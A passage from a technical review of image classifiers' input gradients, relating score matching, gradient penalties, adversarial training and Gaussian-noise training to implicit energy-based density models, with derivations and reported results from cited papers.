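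The third test evaluated the gradient maps. Srinivas and Fleuret ranked each image's pixels by the gradient, replaced the least relevant ones with the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. They measured accuracy rather than the change in a logit because that change is a density ratio, so it would test the implicit density instead of the classifier's decisions. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best and the anti-score-matched one did worst.

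Robust networks might be less affected by missing pixels, so a second test used all four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. The gradients ranked in the same order as before, and those from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels it did not need. The trends were similar on CIFAR-10. The logit-gradient maps also looked most structured for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and noisiest for the anti-score-matched one.

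These results fit the hypothesis but don't isolate the cause. Anti-score-matching makes the density worse by adding curvature, and we would expect a more sharply curved function to have noisier gradients under any of the accounts. A cleaner intervention would change only the shared function $g$, leaving every prediction unchanged.

### Why the gradient penalty did better

The gradient-norm penalty beat score matching on the GAN-test and lost less accuracy, even though it lacks the term that places a peak at the data. Srinivas and Fleuret called this surprising and concluded that such networks model the density without being trained to.

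They also tried 20 settings of score matching. The best reached 85.64% on the GAN-test, compared with 80.07% for the gradient penalty, and had an accuracy of 75.37%. But the results varied widely with the settings. Making the stability penalty ten times weaker reduced the GAN-test score to 63.96%, and making it ten times stronger reduced it to 68.94%. The best setting gave score matching only a hundredth of the weight it had in the main experiment. Only one setting was more accurate than the gradient-penalised network. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 76.77%, but its GAN-test score was 65.91%. They reported only one setting of the gradient penalty, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better when both are well tuned.

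There is another way to explain the gradient penalty's success, which doesn't involve fitting a density. Each logit gradient is the gradient of the log-sum-exp plus that of the log-probability $\log p_y$. The log-probability gradients average to zero when weighted by the probabilities, so the squared lengths add up:

$$\sum_y p_y \|\nabla f_y\|^2 = \Big\|\nabla \log \sum_y e^{f_y}\Big\|^2 + \sum_y p_y \|\nabla \log p_y\|^2 .$$

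If labels occur with the probabilities the classifier assigns, the left side is the average gradient-norm penalty at an image. The last term doesn't depend on $g$, and subtracting the log-sum-exp from every logit makes the other term on the right zero. The penalty therefore favours a flat marginal density, with logits equal to log-probabilities.

In the two-class example, the penalty averages 5 for the true class scores, (1, −2) and (−1, −2), but 1 for the log-probability gradients, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The penalty removes the −2, which describes what images in general look like, and keeps the part that distinguishes the classes. In a real network, $g$ can't vary freely, because the same weights also determine the predictions. To the extent that it can, the penalty moves the implicit density away from the data density.

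This would explain the GAN-test result, since the test uses a classifier to evaluate the images, and a classifier responds to class differences. It is also compatible with the density-ratio test, where a flat density gives a ratio of 1. That is better than the result for a network that assigns higher density to noisy images than to real ones.

*Sobolev Regularized Score Difference Estimation in Diffusion Models* (Xie, Blanchet and Xu, 2026) proves that a classifier trained with a gradient penalty can recover the difference between the scores of two distributions. The classifier separates samples from the two distributions, and its single logit estimates the logarithm of the ratio of their densities, so the logit's gradient estimates the difference of their scores. Because there is only one logit, no shift is possible. The training loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the average squared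 gradient. The estimate converges to the true difference as the sample grows, if the penalty weakens at the right rate and the densities are smooth and bounded away from zero.

Xie and colleagues also argued, as in the ripple argument, that an unpenalised classifier can fit the ratio well while fine, shallow oscillations ruin its gradient. On three pairs of two-dimensional distributions, the penalty reduced the gradient error by 19% to 53%. With 20 training points from one pair, for example, the error fell from 61.9 to 31.0. These distributions are far simpler than those of photographs, but the results show that a gradient penalty can improve a gradient's direction as well as its length, without any attempt to model the data distribution.

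### Smoothing the marginal density

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, penalised the gradient of the log-sum-exp directly:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \Big\|\nabla \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}\Big\| .$$

They argued that the usual penalty on the correct class's logit smooths only that class's density, so the other classes can still behave erratically. The decomposition above suggests a smaller difference between the two penalties. Averaged over labels, the usual penalty has two terms, one of which is the squared gradient of the marginal log-density. When a classifier is nearly certain of the correct class, the log-sum-exp almost equals that class's logit, so the two penalties act on nearly the same gradient.

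In an unconstrained model, the new penalty wouldn't affect the predictions, because subtracting the log-sum-exp from every logit reduces the penalty to zero and leaves the predictions unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that real networks behave differently. On BlockMNIST, they measured how much of the network's output they could attribute to the irrelevant pattern ("leakage").

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack (%) |
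|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 99.12 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on one logit's gradient | 3.46 | 94.56 | 21.14 |
| Penalty on the marginal density | 2.26 | 93.05 | 29.36 |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 2.31 | 98.97 | 28.05 |

The marginal penalty reduced leakage as much as adversarial training did, but it lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. The improvement under attack must come from a change in the classifier's decisions, since shifting all the logits equally can't alter them. The leakage figures are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues' notation suggests that they computed leakage from logits, in which case part of the reduction could come from a change in $g$ that doesn't affect the decisions.

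They also compared their marginal penalty with score matching on two datasets with misleading cues. In CelebA-Hair, most of the blond people are women, so a network that predicts hair colour tends to rely on gender. In Waterbirds, the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst-affected group of images, was 50% on CelebA-Hair for an ordinary network, 60% with score matching, 83% with the usual gradient penalty and 86% with the marginal penalty. The difference between the last two is within the spread between runs. On Waterbirds, score matching and the gradient penalty both lowered worst-group accuracy from 63% to 58%, while the marginal penalty left it at about 64%.

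A marginal density with small gradients is close to flat, but the density of photographs is not. In these experiments, score matching did no better than a penalty that flattens the density, which suggests that fitting the data density is not what makes networks rely on the right features. However, the experiments measure reliance on misleading cues more directly than they measure how gradients look.

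### Training the density directly

Grathwohl and colleagues did not leave the marginal density to chance. They trained networks, which they called joint energy-based models (JEMs), to maximise

$$\log p_\theta(x, y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \log p_\theta(x) .$$

The first term is ordinary classification. Only the second depends on $g$, so it determines what cross-entropy leaves open. To train this second term, they generated images by Langevin sampling from the network's own marginal density and adjusted the weights to raise the log-sum-exp at real images and lower it at generated ones.

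On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 92.9% of test images correctly, against 93.6% for the same architecture trained only to classify. It also generated recognisable images and was more robust to adversarial examples. A good classifier can thus also be a reasonable density model, but ordinary training doesn't make it one. Accuracy fell to 30.1% when Grathwohl and colleagues instead trained the density within each class. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) extends the approach by modelling adversarial images jointly with clean ones.

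JEMs allow a more gradual test of the hypothesis than four separate training methods. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture and data, varying the weight on the density term from 0 (classification only) to 1 (density only). It compared them with people on six benchmarks. The most relevant, ClickMe, compares a network's attribution maps with maps of the parts of an image that people clicked to show what helped them recognise the object.

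On all six benchmarks, the most human-like network had an intermediate weight, often around 0.5. Some density training therefore helped, as Srinivas and Fleuret would predict, but more was not always better. The fully generative end isn't a fair test of their hypothesis, because $\log p_\theta(x)$ contains no labels and so nothing ties each logit to a particular class. Near that end, training also puts less and less weight on classifying well. The ImageNet networks, which Chang Ortega and colleagues used for ClickMe, took an autoencoder's compressed codes as input, not pixels, so the result may not apply to ordinary input gradients.

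*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* examines the shared (marginal) and class-specific parts of the logit gradient separately for an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50. It marks the 10% of pixels with the largest derivatives of the joint, marginal and class log-probabilities, and finds that the network picks up the shapes of objects. It also derives a link between adversarial training and matching the gradient of the true class probability. It describes this link as analogous to score matching but not identical, because a class probability doesn't integrate to one over all images. The theorem concerns the class-specific part of the gradient, which doesn't change when all the logits are shifted together, so it doesn't explain why the marginal part has any structure.

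## Adversarial training as the fitting of an energy function

The cross-entropy loss alone can't determine a classifier's implicit density. Yet following the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier produces recognisable images, which suggests that its density is related to the distribution of real images. The energy account attributes this to a similarity between adversarial training and the usual way of fitting an energy function to data.

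### Cross-entropy as a difference between energies

The density that Grathwohl and colleagues defined from the logits gives a classifier two energies. The joint energy is lower the better an image and a label fit together. The marginal energy is lower the more typical the image is, whatever its label:

$$E(x,y) = -f_y(x), \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)} .$$

The cross-entropy loss is $-f_y(x) + \log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which is the difference between them:

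$$\ell = E(x,y) - E(x) .$$

If the correct logit is 5 and the only other logit is 1, the joint energy is −5, the marginal energy is about −5.02 and the loss is about 0.02. The two energies are nearly equal whenever the network assigns the correct class a probability near 1.

Fitting an energy model by maximum likelihood means minimising the average of $-\log p_\theta(x) = E_\theta(x) + \log Z_\theta$ over real images. The constant $Z_\theta$ depends on the weights $\theta$, and the derivative of its logarithm is minus the average of $\nabla_\theta E_\theta$ over the model's own distribution. The gradient of the training loss is therefore

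$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{model}}\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x') .$$

Each training step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of samples from the model. These two effects cancel once the model's distribution matches that of the data.

Suppose again that the data are numbers with mean 0 and variance 4, and take $E = ax^2/2$, so the model is a Gaussian with variance $1/a$. The derivative of the energy with respect to $a$ is $x^2/2$, which averages 2 over the data and $1/(2a)$ over the model's samples. At $a = 1$ the gradient of the loss is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so training reduces $a$ and the density widens. Training stops at $a = 1/4$, as it did with score matching.

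The samples usually come from Langevin sampling started from noise, and training with them is often unstable. But training needs them, because otherwise a model could lower its energy everywhere without learning anything about the data.

### Flattening the energy near real images

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, compared adversarial training with the training of energy models and found that the steps run in opposite directions. Training an energy model moves noise to lower energy and then raises the energy at the point it reaches, whereas adversarial training moves a real image to higher energy and then lowers the energy there. They argued that both procedures leave the energy low and smooth around real images, so that moving towards lower energy leads to a realistic image.

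Zhu and colleagues tracked the energies over 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On average, the attacks raised the joint energy of an image with its correct label, and the weight updates lowered it again. The updates sometimes raised the marginal energy and sometimes lowered it, with no clear trend. They also plotted the joint energy around a real image along two random directions. It was lower and flatter in a robust network than in an ordinary one, where it changed sharply, although the robust network's lowest point was still slightly away from the image.

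The loss would produce roughly these measurements even without the energy approaching that of the data. If a training step could adjust each logit at an attacked image directly, it would raise the correct logit at rate $1-p_y$ and lower every other logit $k$ at rate $p_k$, so the joint energy would always fall. The log-sum-exp would change at rate $p_y - \sum_k p_k^2$. For two classes this equals $(2p_y-1)(1-p_y)$, so the marginal energy would fall at attacked images that the network still classifies correctly and rise at misclassified ones. This could explain why the marginal energy fluctuated.

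The argument also lacks a counterpart to the samples whose energy maximum-likelihood training raises. Adversarial training raises the energies of wrong labels at the same image, but it has no term that raises the energy of static or of anything else far from a photograph. An energy can be low and flat around every training image and still be lower elsewhere. Flatness also limits the gradient's length but does not determine its direction.

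### Splitting the likelihood gradient

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, derived a closer connection. They began with the maximum-likelihood gradient for images and labels together. Given a real image $x$ with label $y$, and a sample $\hat x$ with label $\hat y$ from the model, the likelihood rises along the average of $\nabla_\theta f_y(x) - \nabla_\theta f_{\hat y}(\hat x)$. Adding and subtracting $\nabla_\theta f_y(\hat x)$ splits this into

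$$\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f_y(x) - \nabla_\theta f_y(\hat x)}_{\text{consistency}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta f_y(\hat x) - \nabla_\theta f_{\hat y}(\hat x)}_{\text{contrastive}} .$$

The consistency part compares two images under the same label, and the contrastive part compares two labels on the same image. Averaging the contrastive part over the labels that the model assigns to $\hat x$ gives

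$$\nabla_\theta f_y(\hat x) - \sum_k p_k(\hat x)\,\nabla_\theta f_k(\hat x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid \hat x) .$$

If $\hat x$ is an adversarial example made from $x$, this is exactly the direction of an adversarial training step. Wang and colleagues therefore described adversarial training as biased maximum-likelihood training and proposed that this is why robust classifiers can generate images.

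To see how much the missing part matters, suppose a two-class model gives $\hat x$ a probability of 0.6 for the correct class. The table lists the rate at which each part of the gradient would change each logit if training adjusted the logits directly.

| Part of the gradient | Correct logit at $x$ | Correct logit at $\hat x$ | Other logit at $\hat x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +1 | −1 | 0 |
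| Contrastive | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | +1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The total raises the density at the real image and lowers it at the sample, as it should. At the sample, the log-sum-exp falls at a rate of 0.52. The contrastive part alone would raise it there slightly, at a rate of 0.08, and leave it unchanged at the real image. The consistency part accounts for nearly all of the shift in density from samples to data. Ordinary adversarial training leaves that part out, which is also why the two derivations seem to treat adversarial examples so differently. Maximum likelihood would lower the correct logit at $\hat x$, while adversarial training raises it.

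The other approximation is to use adversarial examples as samples from the model. Wang and colleagues justified this by comparing the update rules. Ignoring projection and rescaling, an attack moves an image along $\nabla_x E(x,y) - \nabla_x E(x)$, while Langevin sampling from the marginal density moves it along $-\nabla_x E(x)$ and adds noise. Both updates include $-\nabla_x E(x)$, which makes the image more likely under the model. But the attack also moves the image away from its label, starts from a real photograph and stays within a small ball around it. For the CIFAR-10 network they used to generate images, the ball had a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Training on such points can't correct high densities that the model assigns to images further away.

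The contrastive part is a sensible classification loss only because the attack makes $\hat x$ from $x$. If $\hat x$ were instead drawn independently of $x$, as in the likelihood gradient, $y$ would be the label of an unrelated photograph, and the contrastive part would train the network to give $\hat x$ a random label.

When $\hat x = x$, adversarial training reduces to ordinary training: the consistency part vanishes and the contrastive part is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. Wang and colleagues used this to argue that ordinary classifiers generate poor images because their training never includes points away from the data. By the same reasoning, adversarial training includes only points in the immediate neighbourhood of the data.

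They also tried to restore the consistency part by adding a penalty on the squared difference between the correct class's logit at the clean image and at the attacked one. With this penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255 rose from 52.2% to 55.2% for a ResNet-18 and from 53.6% to 57.0% for a larger network. TRADES, an established variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images, reached 54.3% and 57.0% respectively.

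However, this experiment doesn't test the missing term. The consistency part of the likelihood gradient raises the correct logit at the clean image and lowers it at the attacked one. An attack normally lowers the correct logit already, so following that gradient would widen the gap between the two, whereas the penalty narrows it. The experiment also measured robustness, which is little evidence of whether the network had learned a better density.

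### Attacks that raise one energy and lower the other

*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) reported that untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong answer, produced images with much lower energy than the originals. This seems to be the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. Lower energy means higher density under the network's own model, so the attacked images were more typical by that measure than the real photographs.

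The two results concern different energies. Zhu and colleagues called adversarial examples high-energy because of their joint energy with the correct label, while Mirza and colleagues were describing marginal energy. An attack that raises $E(x,y) - E(x)$ can raise the joint energy while lowering the marginal energy. Suppose it changes the correct class's logit from 5 to 3 and the other class's logit from 1 to 9. The joint energy rises from −5 to −3, and the marginal energy falls from about −5 to −9.

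The change in marginal energy depends on the attack. When Mirza and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the marginal energy fell sharply, and more steps lowered it further. Targeted attacks raised it, because they reduce $E(x,y_t) - E(x)$ for a chosen wrong class $y_t$, and raising $E(x)$ reduces this difference. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy, fooled the network but left the marginal energy almost unchanged. Low marginal energy is therefore a side effect of attacking the cross-entropy rather than a property of all adversarial examples. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) extended these comparisons to ImageNet.

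Those measurements all come from ordinary networks. Among eight robust CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracy under attack ranging from 49% to 71%, the more robust networks tended to have a difference in marginal energy between clean and attacked images that was closer to zero. During standard adversarial training, the two energies stayed close until the network started to overfit, meaning that its accuracy on attacked test images got worse as training continued. Then $E(x) - E(x^\star)$, where $x^\star$ is the attacked version of the training image $x$, fell well below zero, so the attacked images had the higher marginal energy, the reverse of what happens in an ordinary network.

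A failed attack would have this effect. If it changes the logits from 9 and 1 to 8 and 2, the network is still confident in the correct class, and both energies rise by about 1. Consistent with this, Mirza and colleagues also observed that the gap was largest for low-energy training images, whose attacked copies had losses close to zero.

The small gap in marginal energy between clean and attacked photographs in highly robust networks has been interpreted as a sign of a smooth energy landscape. That is reasonable, but the gap is weaker evidence of a good density model. An attacked photograph is slightly less typical than a clean one, so an accurate density model should presumably give it a higher marginal energy, and a network that gives both the same energy does not capture this difference.

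The result also weakens the case for treating adversarial examples as samples from the network's density. An ordinary network assigns them a high density, as the comparison with Langevin sampling would suggest. But when adversarial training works well, the network's adversarial examples are no longer especially likely under its own density.

### Making images with a robust classifier

To generate an image of a given class, Santurkar and colleagues sampled a blurry starting image from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of that class's images, then followed the gradient to lower the loss. This is a targeted attack with a large budget. It lowers the joint energy but raises the marginal energy, which should make the image less typical.

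Zhu and colleagues therefore proposed leaving out the marginal term and following the gradient of the logit alone. They judged the resulting images of ships better, but only by eye. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The Inception Score uses a separate network to classify the generated images, and is higher when the classifications are confident and varied. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and is lower when they are more alike.

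| Change at each step | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Lower joint energy, raise marginal energy | 9.26 | 56.72 |
| Lower joint energy only | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| Lower both | 9.80 | 55.91 |

The energy account predicts this order. The order is also evidence that the marginal energy of a robust network isn't arbitrary, because a function added to every logit would affect the last two rows but not the first. However, the differences in FID are tiny, and the update rules for the last two rows also add random noise. The marginal term matters less than other details of the procedure. Santurkar and colleagues reported an Inception Score of 7.5 for the same network with the same kind of targeted attack, compared with 9.26 here.

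In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the gradient of the joint energy was larger than that of the marginal energy at the start of generation, and the two gradients became similar later. We would expect them to become similar as the network grows confident in the class, because the two energies are then almost equal and their difference, the loss, has little gradient left. Following the logit could therefore help only because it still has a gradient when the loss has flattened out, even if the marginal energy contains no useful information about images.

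The starting point matters even more. With a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Mirza and colleagues obtained an Inception Score of 7.18 and an FID of 65 from Gaussian starting points, but 1.82 and 357 from random noise. The lowest possible Inception Score is 1. Starting from a random combination of the main ways in which a class's images vary raised the Inception Score to 7.66, although the FID worsened to 97. In principle, sampling from an accurate density would turn noise into realistic images, given enough steps. These runs took 150 steps or fewer, so slow sampling may partly explain the poor results from noise, but the images from a robust classifier clearly depend heavily on the real images used to construct their starting points.

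If adversarial training fitted a density, we might also expect more robust networks to generate better images. Mirza and colleagues compared four networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| Training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.25 | 7.96 | 72.15 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 7.19 | 72.51 |
| MART (extra weight on misclassified images) | 56.29 | 8.11 | 66.98 |
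| TRADES with millions of synthetic images | 70.69 | 7.66 | 97.38 |

The most robust network had the worst FID. The suspected reason is that TRADES weakens generation by measuring an attack's effect as the change in predictions instead of the cross-entropy. Standard adversarial training used different sampling settings, though, so the comparison isn't clean. With $\ell_2$ training, the network trained on synthetic images had an FID of 31, better than the standard network's 45. Even so, accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how well a classifier generates images.

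### Training on the joint energy

Zhu and colleagues also designed a training method to match their theory, called joint energy adversarial training (JEAT). They first showed that attacks that only raise the joint energy are as effective as ordinary attacks on the loss. The energy attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.39% to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for attacks on the loss. JEAT trains on the energy attacks and adds an explicit density term to the cross-entropy loss, as Grathwohl and colleagues did for their joint energy-based model (JEM).

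Images from JEAT had an Inception Score of 8.80 and an FID of 38.24, compared with 7.50 and 60.90 for an ordinary robust classifier. Adversarial training may not explain this difference, because JEM scored 8.66 and 38.40 without it. Mirza and colleagues report 7.91 and 56.85 for an intermediate version with the new attacks but without the density term. Most of the improvement therefore came from modelling the density explicitly.

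A completely flat energy scores exactly 0 on the score-matching objective, and the correct energy scores below 0. In the earlier example with a variance of 4, the best possible value was −1/8. For the joint energy, Zhu and colleagues reported 6.97 for an ordinary network, 2.83 for an adversarially trained one, 0.33 for JEM and 0.023 for JEAT, and interpreted the decrease as a better match to the data. By this measure, however, all four networks fit the data worse than a constant energy would. If their logits were piecewise linear, as is common, the second derivatives were zero almost everywhere and the figures depend only on the size of the gradient.

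*Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) combined JEM with adversarial training in another way and reported better images than either a robust classifier or JEM. The benefit over JEM is doubtful, though, because *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the combined model at 8.71 and 41.17, slightly worse than JEM on both measures.

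### Learning where images are, but not how common they are

Adversarial training can also produce an image generator without learning a density. Yin, Li and Rohde showed this in 2022 with a classifier with only two classes, real images and images from outside the dataset. Attacks alter the outside images to maximize the classifier's output for "real", and training then lowers that output on the altered images. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this procedure raises the marginal energy of images other than the data.

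The output is $D(x) = \sigma(-E(x))$, where $E$ is the energy and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If $D$ were higher at some real images than at others, ideal attacks would move every outside image to the point where $D$ is highest, and training would lower $D$ there. This continues until $D$ has the same value $c$ at all real images and is no higher anywhere else. The training objective is then $\log c + \log(1-c)$, which is largest at $c = 1/2$, so the energy is 0 at every real image.

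The classifier has then learned the support of the data, meaning the set of images that can occur, but gives common and rare images the same energy. Following the gradient from an image outside this set can still lead into it, so good generated images do not prove that the classifier has learned the density. In practice, attacks take a limited number of steps and stop at many different places, which makes the images varied.

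Yin and colleagues added this objective to ordinary adversarial training, using the marginal energy of a many-class classifier as $E(x)$. At the ideal solution, each logit equals $\log p(y \mid x)$ and the marginal energy is again constant on the data. The logit gradients along the data manifold would therefore contain only what distinguishes the classes, and no marginal score. A gradient-norm penalty favours the same kind of solution when the shared part of the logits can vary freely.

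### What an explicit generative term adds

Yin and colleagues' experiments give the most direct evidence on how much ordinary adversarial training leaves out. The researchers took networks that were already robust and continued training them with the generative term, so each pair in the table shares the same architecture and first stage of training. The attacks are bounded in Euclidean norm, by 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

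| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Adversarial only | 92.43 | 75.73 | 28.41 |
| | With generative term | 91.92 | 75.75 | 9.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 64.91 | 39.96 | 15.12 |
| | With generative term | 61.31 | 39.96 | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | Adversarial only | 71.25 | 45.86 | 37.33 |
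| | With generative term | 64.45 | 45.84 | 6.23 |

Within each pair, the robustness is almost identical but the FID falls by more than half, so equally robust networks can have very different energies. Generation started from photographs outside the dataset, which partly explains why even the purely adversarial networks have better FIDs than in earlier work. Yin and colleagues list zero sampling steps for a third ImageNet network, a ConvNeXt-L, before the generative term was added, so its FID of 44.46 seems to be that of the unaltered starting images. With the generative term, its FID was 3.29, better than the FIDs of two strong diffusion models in the same comparison (4.59 and 3.60).

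This suggests that ordinary adversarial training shapes the energy near the data, where its attacks reach, and leaves much of the energy elsewhere undetermined. The classifier's gradients can then turn a blurry average of ships into a recognisable ship, but the classifier doesn't learn how likely different images are.

Adversarial training still helped the generative term. The 2022 method needed an explicit penalty on the energy's gradient to keep training stable. Yin and colleagues found that the gradient exploded under standard training but stayed bounded under adversarial training, even without the penalty. The benefit they identified is therefore a limit on the gradient's size, which all the robust objectives share.

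Image quality and robustness also trade off against each other. On CIFAR-10, using 50 attack steps instead of 40 to make the contrasting images improved the FID from 9.12 to 7.57, but reduced accuracy under attack from 75.75% to 74.65%. Density training on its own provides only limited robustness. Zhu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 6.11% for JEM and 30.55% for JEAT under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255.

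*Your Classifier Can Do More*, which proposes another hybrid, describes adversarial examples as lying in a low-density region, where an energy model should assign higher energy. Ordinary adversarial training instead lowers the joint energy of these examples with their correct labels. A hybrid can keep the correct label likely for an attacked image while making the image itself less likely, but this again requires a term that acts on the marginal energy.

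The generative term also improves the images produced by making smaller changes to real photographs, which are closer to what a gradient map describes. Yin and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images towards another class using their network, which has this term, and RATIO, a classifier trained adversarially on images from both inside and outside the dataset. RATIO needed a change of Euclidean length 8 to reach a confidence of 0.89 in the new class, and the altered images had an average FID of 43.18 relative to real images of that class. Their network reached a similar confidence with a change of length 4 and an FID of 25.53.

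## How training with noise turns a classifier into a comparison of denoisers

Ordinary adversarial training leaves much of a classifier's energy undetermined. Training on images with added Gaussian noise is easier to analyse because the gradient of the best possible classifier has an exact formula. The gradient is proportional to the difference between two reconstructions of the clean image, one that uses the class label and one that doesn't. This result follows from an old statistical formula for removing noise.

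### Tweedie's formula

Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel of a clean image $x$ gives a noisy image $\tilde x$. Many clean images could have produced $\tilde x$. The ideal denoiser returns their average, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x]$, weighted by their probability given $\tilde x$.

The density of noisy images is an average of Gaussian bumps, one around each clean image:

$$p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi_\sigma(\tilde x - x)\big] .$$

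Here $\phi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. The gradient of a bump is the bump itself multiplied by $(x-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{x-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}\,\phi_\sigma(\tilde x - x)\Big] .$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde x)$ turns the left side into a score. On the right, it turns the bumps into weights, and by Bayes' rule these are the probabilities of the possible clean images given the noisy one. The result is Tweedie's formula:

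$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x] - \tilde x}{\sigma^2} .$$

*A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) proves the formula the same way. The clean images don't need a density of their own, so the formula also holds when they lie exactly on a thin surface.

If clean data are numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1, the noisy data have variance 5 and their score is $-\tilde x/5$. The denoiser is therefore $\tilde x - \tilde x/5$, which turns an observed 5 into an estimate of 4.

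Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). Statisticians use it to correct the largest of many noisy estimates, which are probably too high. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the denoised image as the result of one step up the log-density, with step size $\sigma^2$. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that the score also equals minus the expected noise divided by $\sigma^2$. Estimating the noise, the clean image or the score is therefore the same task.

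### Learning a score by denoising

Vincent used this connection in 2011 to fit scores without the second derivatives that make ordinary score matching expensive. Denoising score matching trains a network $s$ to predict the direction from each noisy image back to the clean image it came from:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| s(\tilde x) - \frac{x - \tilde x}{\sigma^2} \Big\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| s(\tilde x) - \nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x) \big\|^2 + \text{constant} .$$

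For a fixed $\tilde x$, the target on the left varies with the clean image that produced $\tilde x$. The average squared error is therefore the squared distance from $s$ to the target's average, plus the target's variance. The target's average is the score, by Tweedie's formula, and the variance doesn't depend on $s$, so the two sides agree.

The network learns the score of the noisy data. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* notes that this score approximates the score of the clean data only if the noise is weak. Diffusion models learn scores in this way at many noise levels.

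### The classifier's gradient

A classifier that trains on noisy images with cross-entropy never compares its output with a clean image. It only receives labels. But the cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier returns the true probability of each class given the noisy image, $p_\sigma(y \mid \tilde x)$. As for any ideal classifier, the gradient of its logarithm is the class-conditional score minus the unconditional one, here for noisy images. Tweedie's formula applies to both scores. For the class-conditional score, the average runs only over clean images of class $y$, a version that *Conditional Denoising Model as a Physical Surrogate Model* (2026) derives. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels $\tilde x$:

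$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y \mid \tilde x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x, y] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x]}{\sigma^2} .$$

So the gradient points from the best guess at the clean image to the best guess given that it belongs to class $y$.

Suppose there are only two possible images, the numbers 1 and −1, which are equally common and belong to different classes, and let $\sigma = 1$. At $\tilde x = 0$ both are equally likely, so the denoiser without a label returns 0. The denoiser for class 1 always returns 1, so the formula gives a gradient of (1 − 0)/1 = 1. Differentiating the classifier directly gives the same result. The probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-2\tilde x})$, and the derivative of its logarithm is twice the probability of class −1, which at $\tilde x = 0$ is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

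For photographs, the formula suggests why noise training should produce readable gradients. If a blurred shape on a lawn could be a dog or a cat, both denoisers restore much the same grass, so the grass mostly cancels and the difference shows what would make the animal a dog. There is no obvious reason for static to appear in a difference between two averages of photographs. The cancellation isn't perfect, because knowing the class can also change the best guess about the background, as with the white wall whose tint shows the colour of the light.

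The noise level determines how much detail the difference contains. With very strong noise, the denoisers return the average image of the class and the average of all images regardless of $\tilde x$, so the gradient is blurry. With weak noise, each denoiser returns roughly the nearest image from its distribution, and the formula reduces to the earlier result that an ideal gradient points from one class's nearest image to another's.

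Ganz and colleagues used diffusion-based targets that estimated this same difference, so they trained explicitly for what noise training should approach on its own. The gradient-alignment result for noise training in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* comes from differentiating the training loss with respect to the noise variance.

### Noise in training, in prediction and in display

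Researchers add noise to classifiers at three different stages, and only adding it in training makes $p_\sigma(y \mid \tilde x)$ the target.

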